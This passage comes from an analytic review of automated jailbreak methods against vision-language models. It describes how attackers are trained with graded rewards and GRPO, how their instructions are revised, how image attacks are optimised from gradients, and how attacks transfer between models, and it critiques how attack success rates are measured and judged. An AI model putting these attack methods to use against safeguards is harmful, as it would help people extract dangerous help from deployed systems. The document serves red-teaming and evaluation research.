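In the table, the all-or-nothing reward did better than the graded reward for Qwen3-4B and Tiny Aya, with no overlap between the two rewards' confidence intervals. The intervals do overlap for the two Llama models. The clearest differences therefore conflict with the paper's abstract, which lists graded rewards as one of the main reasons for success.

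When Mohammedalamen and colleagues put separate safety filters around the models, successes became rarer, and the graded reward did better than the all-or-nothing reward in every combination. This suggests that an all-or-nothing reward works well once the attacker succeeds often enough to learn from it. It then has the advantage that it gives no credit for near misses, which matters when the grade is a poor guide to harm, since a reply can resemble a harmful one without containing anything useful. MM-Plan's grades came from a judge model that assessed harm directly, so they were probably less misleading than a similarity score.

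Another solution is to start with an attacker that already succeeds sometimes. *Jailbreak-R1* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) first fine-tunes a text attacker on existing jailbreaks, and gradually introduces rewards for successful attacks in the last of three training stages.

### Revising the instructions before the weights

*Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (Cui, Pang and colleagues, August 2026) introduces MAMJ, a different way of learning from failures that improves the attacker's written instructions before training its weights. A written explanation of why an attack failed can be useful even when every attempt in a group has the same score.

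The attacker is Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, an open reasoning model. It writes a text prompt and an image description, from which a separate model generates the picture. GPT-4o is both the victim during training and the judge. The first stage repeats these steps:

1. Attack three goals using the current instructions.
2. Have a critic model diagnose each failure separately.
3. Have the same model combine the diagnoses and rewrite the instructions.
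4. Attack the same three goals again, and discard the new instructions unless they do better.
5. Test any surviving version on 26 other goals and add it to an archive. The next round starts from an archived version, with better odds for versions that have the best result on many of the 26 goals.

Step 4 uses only three goals, so if an attack can only succeed or fail, a rewrite that made no real difference could pass by luck up to a third of the time. Most of the real selection therefore has to happen in step 5. The published breakdown of one run implies that only two of 13 rewrites survived. Cui and colleagues repeated the whole search seven times and kept the instructions that did best on the 26 goals.

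The second stage keeps these instructions fixed and trains the weights with GRPO, using four attempts per goal. Sixty updates with 32 goals each make 7,680 attacks. Image generation accounted for about 97% of the computation, because generating one picture took about as much computation as processing 700,000 tokens of text. MM-Plan avoided image generation by cropping, masking and blurring existing images.

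| Version of the attacker | ASR on GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.4% |
| Revised instructions only | 68.7% |
| Trained weights only | 63.2% |
| Both | 82.0% |

Revising the instructions achieved slightly more than training the weights, and used 1,092 attacks instead of 7,680. This first stage resembles how TreeTeaming's orchestrator rewrites a strategy to address its main cause of failure, except that MAMJ writes one set of instructions for all goals.

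Cui and colleagues also tested GRPO's central group comparison. Comparing each attempt only with others at the same goal gave an ASR of 82.0%, versus 76.8% when comparing it with every attempt in the batch and 72.4% when comparing it with a running average of all rewards. Without separate groups, a mediocre attempt at an easy goal can look better than a very good attempt at a hard one.

### What MAMJ achieved

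The main test used all of MM-SafetyBench. MAMJ had two rounds per question and IDEATOR had three, with the same attacker model and image generator. The abstract and the results table give different figures for MAMJ:

| Victim | FigStep | IDEATOR | MAMJ (results table) | MAMJ (abstract) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.40% | 61.85% | 82.02% | 81.0% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 14.40% | 56.67% | 79.29% | 78.9% |
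| Seed 2.0 | 22.50% | 62.92% | 83.04% | 82.3% |

These discrepancies are too small to affect the ranking. The FigStep results are more worrying, because the rows for GPT-4o and Gemini-3-Pro-Preview are identical to two decimal places in all 13 categories. Two models are very unlikely to match so exactly, so one row is probably a copying error. This doesn't affect MAMJ's scores, but it makes FigStep's result on at least one of the two models unreliable.

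MAMJ's lead over IDEATOR on GPT-4o also depends heavily on the type of question. Three categories (legal opinions, financial advice and government decisions) contain about a quarter of the questions but account for about half of the lead. On government decisions, MAMJ scored 85% and IDEATOR 27%. On illegal activity, where a successful jailbreak is usually more alarming, MAMJ scored slightly lower (87.6% against IDEATOR's 89.7%).

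Part of the trained attacker's advantage may come from training on goals similar to the benchmark's questions. Cui and colleagues wrote MAMJ's 1,072 training goals by following MM-SafetyBench's procedure, and removed only close copies of test questions. On 500 questions from another benchmark, SafeBench, the trained attacker scored 87.8% and IDEATOR 79.0%, a lead of about nine points compared with 20 on MM-SafetyBench. However, IDEATOR also scored higher on SafeBench than on MM-SafetyBench, which left less room for improvement.

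Defences had a similar effect. MAMJ was trained against an unprotected GPT-4o. With AdaShield, which puts a safety instruction before the user's message, its ASR fell from 82.0% to 52.7%, and IDEATOR's from 61.9% to 48.0%. With LlavaGuard, a separate model that screens the victim's replies, MAMJ kept a much larger lead (64.2% against 49.6%). Cui and colleagues did not retrain MAMJ against either defence, as a determined attacker could.

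MAMJ's attacker is a VLM, but it runs in text-only mode with its vision encoder inactive, so it never sees the pictures it describes. This may not matter much on MM-SafetyBench, where Cui and colleagues found that most failures came from refusals rather than badly drawn pictures.

MM-Plan's attacker needs vision to locate the parts of an image to crop or hide. Some of its attacks failed because the small planner misidentified an object and based the whole plan on that mistake. The victim model, which often had better vision, then corrected the error.

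### When the attacker refuses

The most capable models are not necessarily the most useful attackers, because they may decline to help. Zhang and colleagues asked several models to write plans for the 320 test items without any training:

| Planner | ASR on Qwen3-VL-8B | ASR on Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 22.5% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25.3% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
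| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5 refused all 320 requests, so its score doesn't measure how well it could plan an attack. Zhang and colleagues conclude that commercial models may become less useful for red teaming as their safeguards improve.

Other studies show that not every model refuses. ARMs runs on GPT-4o, and TreeTeaming worked with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Whether a model refuses may depend largely on how the system divides the work. MM-Plan asks one model for a complete jailbreak plan, while TreeTeaming's actuator receives one strategy and carries it out with image tools. No study has given the same commercial model both kinds of task, so it's unclear how much the division matters.

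Open models are a more reliable choice for an outside tester, because a commercial model may refuse to play the attacker and the company can change its behaviour at any time. A developer can also use an internal version of its own model. Zhang and colleagues did not release their trained planner because it could help people attack real systems, so other testers have to train their own.

### How much a stronger attacker helps

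Li and colleagues measured how much a stronger attacker helps by replacing the models behind TreeTeaming's orchestrator, which writes the strategies, and its actuator. Both originally used Qwen2.5-72B.

| Orchestrator | Actuator | ASR on Qwen3-VL-235B | ASR on Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 76.4% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | Qwen2.5-72B | 80.6% | 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen3-Max | 85.2% | 62.4% |
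| Qwen2.5-72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.8% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.2% | 65.0% |

On Qwen3-VL-235B, Li and colleagues compare a 13.4-point gain from a stronger actuator with a 4.2-point gain from a stronger orchestrator. The first gain came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they tried only as the actuator, and the second came from Qwen3-Max, so the two aren't directly comparable. Qwen3-Max added 8.8 points as the actuator and 4.2 as the orchestrator. The actuator still seems to matter more, which suggests that carrying out an attack was harder than thinking of one.

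Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgrading both models gained only 3.4 points. With 500 questions, each result has a standard error of about two points, so the gain could be due to chance. A better attacker evidently helps more against some victims than others.

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) studied the same question on a much larger scale, using text models. The researchers tested more than 600 attacker-victim pairs with four methods, including PAIR, on 50 harmful requests with up to 25 attempts each. They first removed the attackers' own refusals, so the results reflect skill rather than willingness. They measured general capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

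An attacker's average ASR rose almost in a straight line with its MMLU-Pro score. For a given victim, what mattered was the gap between the two models' scores, $a$ for the attacker and $t$ for the victim:

$$\delta = \text{logit}(a) - \text{logit}(t), \qquad \text{logit}(\text{ASR}) = k\delta + b, \qquad \text{where } \text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The logit stretches percentages near 0 and 100, so the straight line in this formula becomes an S-shaped curve for the ASR itself. Panfilov and colleagues give median values of $k = 1.73$ and $b = -0.79$, leaving out the victims that fitted poorly. These values imply the following success rates:

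| Attacker's MMLU-Pro score | Victim's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 62% | 68% |
| 62% | 62% | 31% |
| 62% | 80% | 9% |

The curve does not account for how much safety training a victim has had. Llama 2 (in three sizes) and the smallest original Llama 3 model were much harder to jailbreak than their scores predicted, even for far more capable attackers. Later Llama models were closer to the general trend. In TreeTeaming, better attackers had no more success against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, perhaps also because the victim's safeguards mattered more than the attacker's ability.

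Attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro than on the scientific and technical parts. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that persuasion draws on some of the same abilities as answering psychology questions. This is only a correlation, and a model that does well on one part of the test usually does well on the others.

They also ran PAIR with different judges inside the loop. A more capable judge was better at picking the most promising prompt, but it didn't increase the number of requests for which at least one of the 25 attempts worked. The judge's scores therefore did little to help the attacker write better prompts. Scores can matter far more in training. In MM-Plan, replacing graded rewards with success-or-failure rewards removed most of the benefit on Claude.

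The attacker's capability also matters when interpreting MM-Plan's lead over its competitors. One competitor, Crescendo, gradually escalates a conversation. Panfilov and colleagues attribute its original success to its use of GPT-4 as the attacker, but Zhang and colleagues ran it with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to match MM-Plan. Using the same model makes the comparison of methods fairer, but it probably understates what Crescendo can do with a stronger attacker.

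Panfilov and colleagues warn that specially trained attackers may not follow their curve, and MM-Plan seems to be an example. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, doubling the size of the untrained planner raised its ASR from 9.7% to 12.8%, while training the smaller planner raised it to 46.3%. Training on 80 items is unlikely to have improved the planner's general knowledge much, so a tester who chose an attacker by its benchmark scores could easily overlook a small model that is far better at jailbreaking.

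## What counts as a successful attack

Three of the teams described so far tested FigStep's typographic images on GPT-4o. The ASR was 3.4% in Li and colleagues' comparison with TreeTeaming, 6.6% in Zhang and colleagues' comparison with MM-Plan, and 14.4% in Cui and colleagues' comparison with MAMJ. SI-Attack, which shuffles the parts of an image and a text, scored 68.57% in the TreeTeaming tests and 8.1% in the MM-Plan tests. Although the attacks and the victim had the same names across tests, the teams made different choices about nearly everything else.

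| | TreeTeaming tests | MM-Plan tests | MAMJ tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 500 from SafeBench | 320 from VE-Safety | 1,680 from MM-SafetyBench |
| Tries for FigStep | 5 | apparently 1 | 1 |
| Tries for SI-Attack | up to 20 | 10 | not tested |
| Judge | Llama Guard 3 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
| What counts | reply classed as unsafe | specific instructions drawn from the image | 4 or 5 on a five-point scale |
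| Plain request | 0.22% | 5.0% | not given |
| FigStep | 3.4% | 6.6% | 14.4% |
| SI-Attack | 68.57% | 8.1% | not tested |

Chance might explain part of the gap between FigStep's two lower scores (17 successes out of 500 and 21 out of 320). It can't explain FigStep's 14.4% score or the 60-point gap between SI-Attack's two results. The number of tries doesn't explain FigStep's scores either, since it did worst where it had the most tries.

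For SI-Attack, the difference in goals probably matters most. GPT-4o complied with more plain requests from VE-Safety than from SafeBench, so VE-Safety isn't simply a harder set. But a VE-Safety request depends on how the parts of a diagram fit together, and cutting the diagram into shuffled patches damages that information. A SafeBench question still works after shuffling as long as the victim can put the words back in order. The MM-Plan judge also applied a stricter standard than Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta that only had to find the reply unsafe. Nobody has changed these conditions one at a time, so it isn't possible to tell how much each contributed to the 60-point difference.

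The higher figure, 68.57%, is also uncertain. No whole number of successes out of 500 gives that percentage, so SI-Attack may have been tested on a different set of goals from TreeTeaming. In an appendix, Li and colleagues give SI-Attack's ASR on GPT-4o as 89.20%, without explaining the difference. That would be higher than TreeTeaming's 87.60%.

### When two rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) starts with a hypothetical medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the old one. Doctors care about future patients, so they use the two figures to estimate survival in a wider population. Nobody would compare two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other, however many patients took part.

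An ASR is an estimate in the same sense. Behind it lies a probability,

$$\alpha = \Pr_{G \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[s(R; G) = 1\big],$$

where $G$ is a goal drawn from some population $\mathcal{D}$, $R$ is the reply that the attack obtains, and $s$ is the true standard of success, as an ideal expert would apply it. The value of $\alpha$ also depends on the conditions of the attack, such as the number of tries. In practice, researchers replace $\mathcal{D}$ with a list of goals and $s$ with a judge.

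Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison of ASRs is meaningful if it meets two conditions. Conceptual coherence requires that the two underlying probabilities be worth comparing, and measurement validity requires that each ASR measure its probability accurately. SI-Attack's 68.57% and 8.1% fail the first condition because they are based on different kinds of goal and different definitions of success, so perfect judges and a larger set of goals still wouldn't make them comparable.

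The argument applies only to red teaming that measures an attack success rate (ASR). A tester who wants to show that a model can fail needs just one genuine example.

### Goals that are barely harmful

SafeBench has ten categories of 50 questions each. Three of the categories are legal opinions, financial advice and health consultation, and they count as much toward the average as malware, fraud and physical harm. MM-SafetyBench has similar categories, as well as political lobbying and government decisions.

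Such categories can account for much of a weak attack's score. In the MAMJ tests, political lobbying, financial advice and legal opinions made up 450 of the 1,680 questions but 135 of FigStep's 242 successes on GPT-4o. FigStep's ASR was 14.4% overall and 8.7% without those three categories. It had no successes on the 97 questions about illegal activity and two on the 154 about fraud, so the overall ASR could mislead readers about how often FigStep got GPT-4o to help with crimes.

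Mild questions do not always raise the ASR, however. TreeTeaming averaged 80% on GPT-4o in SafeBench's three advice categories and 91% in the other seven. This may be because Llama Guard 3 classes a lot of ordinary advice as safe even when the victim model has answered in full. By contrast, the GPT-4o judge in the MAMJ tests used a list of prohibited uses that includes the unauthorised practice of law, finance and medicine.

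Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had written for a large comparison of jailbreaks on text models. Each request was meant to break the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI and Google, but the models answered between 31% and 52% of them without any attack. In the category of political activities, attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although OpenAI's policy prohibited such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in that category with the policy and judged that answering one would clearly break it, answering two would clearly not, and the other seven were borderline. Many of the requests asked whether the model could do something prohibited but didn't ask it to do so. The high attack success rate in this category was therefore poor evidence that the models were unsafe.

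They also object to comparing ASR across categories. If a model's ASR is higher for adult content than for hate speech, its safeguards may be weaker for adult content, or the researchers may have written easier questions for that category. Test sets are rarely calibrated for difficulty, so the rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations. One remedy is to draw the goals from real use, so that a difference in ASR would at least reflect how often users meet each kind of failure.

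Different researchers have published separate test sets named SafeBench, so success rates reported under that name may not be comparable. FigStep's success rate was 3.4% in the TreeTeaming tests and 11.0% on 500 questions in tests by Cui and colleagues, who cite a different SafeBench. In Cui and colleagues' results, 32 of FigStep's 55 successes came from one category of 50 questions.

### What extra attempts do to a rate

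One successful attempt is usually enough for a goal to count as a success, so more attempts can only raise the ASR. The effect is largest for goals that rarely succeed. The table shows the chance of at least one success for a goal that succeeds on 1% of attempts, assuming the attempts are independent.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 75 | 53% |
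| 392 | 98% |

The last row comes from a real comparison, published by Huang and colleagues in 2023. Their method, which samples a model's replies under many settings, had an ASR of 89% on Llama 2, while GCG, the gradient attack on text, had 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new method generated 392 replies per request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model then picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG had one reply per request. They liken this to comparing two-year survival with three-year survival. A fairer test would also have given GCG 392 attempts, using the different suffixes it produces during its 500 optimisation steps.

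They then repeated part of the experiment with different settings. Under most settings, about 20% of individual replies succeeded, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with the temperature, which controls how random the replies are.

An extreme example shows how both can be true. If 20 requests out of 100 always succeed and the rest never do, the ASR is 20% after one try and still 20% after 49. If every request succeeds 20% of the time, the ASR is 20% after one try but practically 100% after 49. Raising the temperature moved the model part of the way from the first situation towards the second, so repeated sampling succeeded on more requests even though the average reply was no more harmful.

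Repeating a plain request is therefore a demanding baseline, as Nguyen and colleagues also found. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 without any attack, 50 times each at a very high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply succeeded. In the original comparison, the best of the 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on that model with about 50 attempts, and most stayed below 60%. The judges weren't identical, so the small gap between 83% and 88% means little. Many of the requests were also mild, as described above, so the 83% overstates how often resampling produces real harm. However, the jailbreaks were tested on the same requests, and most succeeded on fewer of them than resampling did.

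The TreeTeaming tests also allowed some attacks more attempts than others. Li and colleagues sent each of FigStep's image-text pairs to the victim model five times and counted a success if any reply was harmful. TreeTeaming had up to five attempts with each of up to 15 strategies, and after the search it ran every strategy on the questions it had not yet tried with that strategy. It could therefore make up to 75 attempts on a single question, not counting those made with earlier versions of a rewritten strategy.

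How much this helped depends on how the results of the 15 strategies were combined into one ASR. Li and colleagues define the ASR as successful attacks divided by the total number of queries, which doesn't settle the question. If an attack counted as successful when any strategy worked on a question, TreeTeaming had 15 times as many attempts as FigStep. If the published figure is for the best single strategy, both methods had five attempts per question, but TreeTeaming could choose that strategy after seeing the results. The ASR rose with the number of strategies, which is consistent with either method of counting.

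Comparisons with unequal budgets are still useful when the method with fewer attempts wins. MML also had only five tries and still beat TreeTeaming on GPT-4o, so a larger budget for TreeTeaming would only make MML's lead more impressive. Similarly, TreeTeaming's lead over TRUST-VLM on GPT-4o is more impressive because TRUST-VLM had as many as 50 refinements. When the method with more attempts wins, as TreeTeaming does against FigStep on every victim model, the extra attempts may explain the lead.

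Extra attempts also give the judge more chances to make mistakes. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, the table above applies to false successes too. After 75 attempts, about half of the goals would have at least one false success, even if the victim never produced anything harmful. In practice a judge tends to repeat its errors on similar replies, so the number of affected goals would grow more slowly, but a judge that is accurate enough for one reply per goal may still not be accurate enough for 75.

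### Four kinds of judge

*IDEATOR* relied on human reviewers, who can catch a reply that sounds dangerous but contains nothing useful. But human review is slow, and reviewers in different studies may apply different standards for success.

Llama Guard 3, the judge in the TreeTeaming tests, classifies replies as safe or unsafe. It takes little compute to run, and since its weights are public, other researchers can run the same version later. But an unsafe reply doesn't always achieve the attacker's goal. A victim model might describe a crime in alarming terms without giving any of the help the attacker asked for.

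Cui and colleagues had GPT-4o score each reply from 1 to 5 and counted 4 or 5 as a success. A 5 means the victim did what the user asked. A 4 means the reply contains prohibited content but may not directly fulfil the request, and a 3 means the victim went along with the request but its reply was not fully harmful. Moving the cut-off by one point would therefore change what the ASR measures, as well as its size. The tests of ARMs on financial misconduct, for example, counted only the top score.

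In the MM-Plan tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a yes or no verdict, was one of the eight victims, and provided the rewards that trained the attacker. GPT-4o had the same three roles in the MAMJ study. A model may judge its own replies differently from those of other models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that models prefer their own output, but it isn't obvious whether this would raise or lower the ASR. An attacker trained on a judge's scores may also learn to produce conversations that this particular judge overrates.

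Both teams responded by trying other judges. Zhang and colleagues gave 400 conversations to three other models, whose verdicts matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's 97.8% to 99.0% of the time. Cui and colleagues had Seed 2.0 score the replies that GPT-4o had already scored. MAMJ's ASR changed from 82.0% to 81.1%, and FigStep's from 14.4% to 14.5%.

The second check is weaker than it looks, because two judges can reach the same total while disagreeing about individual replies. For FigStep, the new judge found fewer successes on health questions (11.9% instead of 14.7%) and more on government decisions (7.4% instead of 5.4%). The check does help explain why the main results have identical FigStep rows for GPT-4o and Gemini-3-Pro-Preview. The new scores are for GPT-4o's replies and are close to the published row in every category, so the Gemini row is probably the copy.

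### Why an accurate judge can still mislead

Changing the judge can reverse which model appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues describe results in which the same jailbreak had an ASR of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with ChatGPT as the judge. In another case, the ASR was zero on every model when the judge only looked for certain phrases, but reached 43% on GPT models with a more careful judge.

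Overall accuracy isn't enough to prevent this. Let TPR be the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless replies that it wrongly counts as successes. With one attempt per goal, the expected result is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two victims both have a true ASR of 50% and the judge labels 80% of each victim's replies correctly. The expected ASR can still be 46% for one victim and 60% for the other. For the first, the judge labels 76% of harmful replies and 16% of harmless ones as harmful. For the second, it labels 90% of harmful replies and 30% of harmless ones as harmful.

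Real judges make different errors on different models. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that their judges often mistook one type of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models. Errors can also depend on the attack. Strings of random-looking characters sometimes make a victim ramble, and some judges count the rambling as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each victim and each attack.

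Li and colleagues compared Llama Guard 3's judgments with those of three people on 200 replies. The people agreed well with each other, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Llama Guard 3 matched their majority on 91% of the replies and GPT-4o-mini on 94%. When GPT-4o-mini re-scored TreeTeaming's attacks on GPT-4o, the ASR rose from 87.6% to 89.8%. Li and colleagues did not re-score the competing attacks, whose ASR might have risen more or less, so TreeTeaming's lead under the new judge is unknown.

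The audit of MM-Plan was larger, covering 400 conversations with Qwen3-VL-8B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the victim models. Half came from the trained planner and half from the untrained one. Nine paid annotators assessed each conversation. Zhang and colleagues included control questions with obvious answers and discarded the work of anyone who failed them or spent less than a minute on a task.

| Question | Agreement with annotators | Precision | Recall |
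|---|---|---|---|
| Did the reply violate safety? | 92.3% | 93.8% | 89.5% |
| Did it give usable help? | 88.5% | 89.8% | 87.4% |

Precision is the share of the judge's successes that the annotators confirmed, and recall is the share of the annotators' successes that the judge found. The results are good for an automated judge, but they also show why agreement between models is limited evidence. The other models agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 98% of the time, while the annotators agreed with it 88.5% of the time on usable help, so the other models must share many of its disagreements with the annotators. The annotators can also be wrong, because whether instructions for a circuit or a chemical would work is a technical question that nine non-experts can all get wrong.

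Claude Sonnet 4.5 also trained the planner, so its precision on the trained planner's conversations alone would be the most useful result. If the planner had learned to exploit the judge during training, the false successes would be concentrated in those conversations. Zhang and colleagues published figures only for all 400 conversations together.

### How far to trust 44 successes

MM-Plan's most striking result is its 13.8% on GPT-5, or 44 successes on 320 items. The simplest measure of its uncertainty is the standard error,

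$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1375 \times 0.8625}{320}} \approx 1.9 \text{ percentage points}.$$

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of 10.0% to 17.5%. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for low rates, is 10.4% to 18.0%. The best competing attack succeeded 10 times, with a Wilson interval of 1.7% to 5.7%. The two Wilson intervals do not overlap, so the choice of test items is unlikely to explain MM-Plan's lead.

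Small samples make some other headline results much less precise. *IDEATOR* reports 94 successes on 100 goals, which gives an interval of 88% to 97%. MAMJ's 86.4% for malware on GPT-4o is 38 successes on 44 questions, with an interval of 73% to 94%. Even FigStep's score of zero on 500 questions against Claude 3.5 Sonnet is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.6%.

These intervals assume that the goals are independent. Some VE-Safety items share a written request, so the 320 items provide somewhat less information than 320 unrelated ones would, and the true interval is wider. They also assume that the judge is always right.

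The audit gives a rough idea of what judge errors could do. Its three figures for usable help imply that the annotators considered about half of the 400 conversations harmful, and that the judge wrongly counted about 10% of the harmless ones. Suppose the judge made errors at the same rates on a victim that is harder to attack:

| True success rate | Recorded ASR | Share of recorded successes that are real |
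|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49% | 89% |
| 10% | 18% | 48% |
| 5% | 14% | 31% |

The judge is equally good in all three rows, but its precision falls because a well-defended victim produces many more harmless replies, any of which the judge could mistake for a success. In the last row, a true success rate of 5% produces almost exactly the ASR that MM-Plan recorded on GPT-5.

That isn't a fair estimate of GPT-5's true rate. With these error rates, any attack on GPT-5 would score at least 10% from false positives alone, but plain requests scored 0.6%, and Crescendo, which also uses long conversations, scored 3.1%. The judge must therefore make far fewer false positives on most of GPT-5's replies than it did in the audit, perhaps because flat refusals are easy to recognise. Trained plans may lead to more borderline replies, which are easier to misjudge, but the audit included no conversations with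 GPT-5 that could confirm this.

Checking the 44 recorded successes by hand would settle most of the doubt. It would cost roughly $380 with nine annotators per conversation at $0.96 per task, the rate Zhang and colleagues paid.

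## Whether attacks found on one model work on others

Even a success confirmed by hand shows a weakness in only one model. An attack transfers when it also works on a model other than the one it was developed against. A tester can send a finished image-text pair to the new model unchanged, or have a trained attacker write new attacks against that model. Testers can add finished pairs to a public test set, but they have to run a trained attacker again for every model.

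### Finished pairs

IDEATOR revises its pairs in response to one victim's replies, so they could easily have worked on that victim alone. To find out, the researchers took the pairs they had made against MiniGPT-4 and sent them to three other open models. *IDEATOR* reports these success rates:

| Victim | No attack | MM-SafetyBench | IDEATOR's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA (2023) | 7% | 46% | 82% |
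| InstructBLIP (2023) | 12% | 29% | 88% |
| Chameleon (2024) | 16% | 22% | 75% |

The pairs had the highest ASR on InstructBLIP, the model most similar to MiniGPT-4, since both use Vicuna as their language model. But they also worked on Chameleon, which processes images and text together from the start instead of attaching a vision encoder to an already trained language model. They probably transferred because they consist of ordinary sentences and recognisable pictures, which mean much the same to any capable VLM.

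The comparison with MM-SafetyBench gives IDEATOR an advantage, because IDEATOR's pairs came from up to 21 attempts per goal on MiniGPT-4, while MM-SafetyBench's pairs were not tuned on any model. The description of the test also omits the number of pairs used per goal. If each new victim model received all 21, the table shows how often at least one of them worked, which is a much weaker result than the same rate for a single pair.

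Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *PHANTOM*. They ran a version of IDEATOR against six open VLMs, collected 1,889 pairs, and sent a fixed selection of 1,100 to 15 models. Among commercial models current in June 2026, the ASR ranged from 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 52.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

More pairs (425) came from attacking Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, than any other model, yet its ASR was only 18.8%, the second lowest of the 15. Ministral-3-14B, also open, had the highest ASR, 72.7%, although none of the pairs came from attacking it. A model's general resistance therefore seems to have mattered more than whether pairs had come from attacking it.

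*Overloading Large Vision-Language Models for Jailbreaking* (2026) found a similarly small advantage to optimising prompts on the model being attacked. Prompts optimised on InternVL3.5, an open model from 2025, succeeded against it 83.9% of the time. Against the same model, prompts optimised on Qwen2-VL succeeded 82.4% of the time, and those optimised on Llama 3.2-Vision succeeded 80.3% of the time.

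### Images computed from gradients

Images computed from gradients are also finished attacks, but their effect depends on how a particular model processes pixels, so we have less reason to expect them to work on other models. In 2024 Schaeffer and colleagues tried to make one image transfer by optimising it against eight open models at once, but it jailbroke only those eight.

Attacks did transfer to some extent between near-copies of a model. When four models had started from identical components and differed only in their training data, an image made for one raised the harmfulness score on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. The effect faded as a model received further training. Attacking eight near-copies of a victim model worked almost perfectly against the victim, but an outsider is unlikely to have eight near-copies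 of a closed commercial model.

Sharing a vision encoder did not make these jailbreaks transfer. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that the choice of encoder largely determined whether adversarial images transferred, but it tested images meant to spoil captions and answers to questions about pictures. Misleading the encoder may be enough to spoil a caption, whereas a jailbreak also has to get the language model to comply.

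Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, report much better transfer from a single image optimised on one model, Qwen2-VL-7B. Their method, UltraBreak, restricts the image to patterns that survive small distortions, and rewards replies with the right meaning instead of an exact wording. The attack also rewords the request, so the useful comparison is with the reworded text alone. These are average success rates on four other open models, released between 2023 and 2025:

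| Attack | SafeBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded text only | 40.8% | 25.5% |
| Text and an image made without the restrictions | 52.0% | 29.9% |
| Text and UltraBreak's image | 71.8% | 57.6% |

On AdvBench, the unrestricted image added an average of only four percentage points to the success rate, which fits the weak transfer that Schaeffer and colleagues found. UltraBreak's image added an average of 32 points, but the gain varied widely between models. On LLaVA-1.6, the text alone succeeded on 91.2% of AdvBench requests, and the image raised this to just 92.9%. On Qwen-VL-Chat, the image raised the rate from 10.4% to 71.9%.

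The evidence on commercial models is weaker. UltraBreak's average success rate was 32.3% on GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, three small models from 2024 and 2025, compared with 20.0% for plain requests. Judging by the percentages, each model was tested on only about 50 requests, and Cui, Li and colleagues had left out the most harmful ones. They tested the reworded text without the image only on open models, so some or all of the 12-point gain may come from the wording. They also found that transfer was generally weaker on larger victim models. UltraBreak shows that gradient-made images can transfer between unrelated small open models, but not whether they transfer to large commercial ones.

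PHANTOM does not answer this question either. One of its attacks, BAP, combines an image optimized using gradients with a prompt that a model rewrites after each failure. BAP had an attack success rate of 49.1% on GPT-5.5, but Gallivanone and colleagues did not test the image and the prompt separately.

### Trained attackers

Zhang and colleagues trained one copy of MM-Plan's planner against Qwen3-VL-8B and another against Claude Sonnet 4.5, both 2025 models. They then tested each copy on both models.

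| Planner | ASR on Qwen3-VL-8B | ASR on Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.5% | 9.7% |
| Trained against Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.4% | 29.7% |
| Trained against Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.6% | 46.3% |

Training the planner against Claude raised the ASR on Claude by 36.6 points, while training it against Qwen raised the ASR on Claude by 20.0 points, or 55% as much. On Qwen, the planner trained against Claude achieved 88% of the gain from training against Qwen directly, and the remaining gap of 3.8 points could be chance. Training against a well-defended model may transfer better because tactics that succeed against it also work on weaker models, whereas a stronger model would refuse some of the tactics learned against a weak one. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only one pair of models.

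Some of the transfer may also come from the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded both training runs as well as the final tests, so a planner that had learned to exploit this judge would keep that advantage against any victim.

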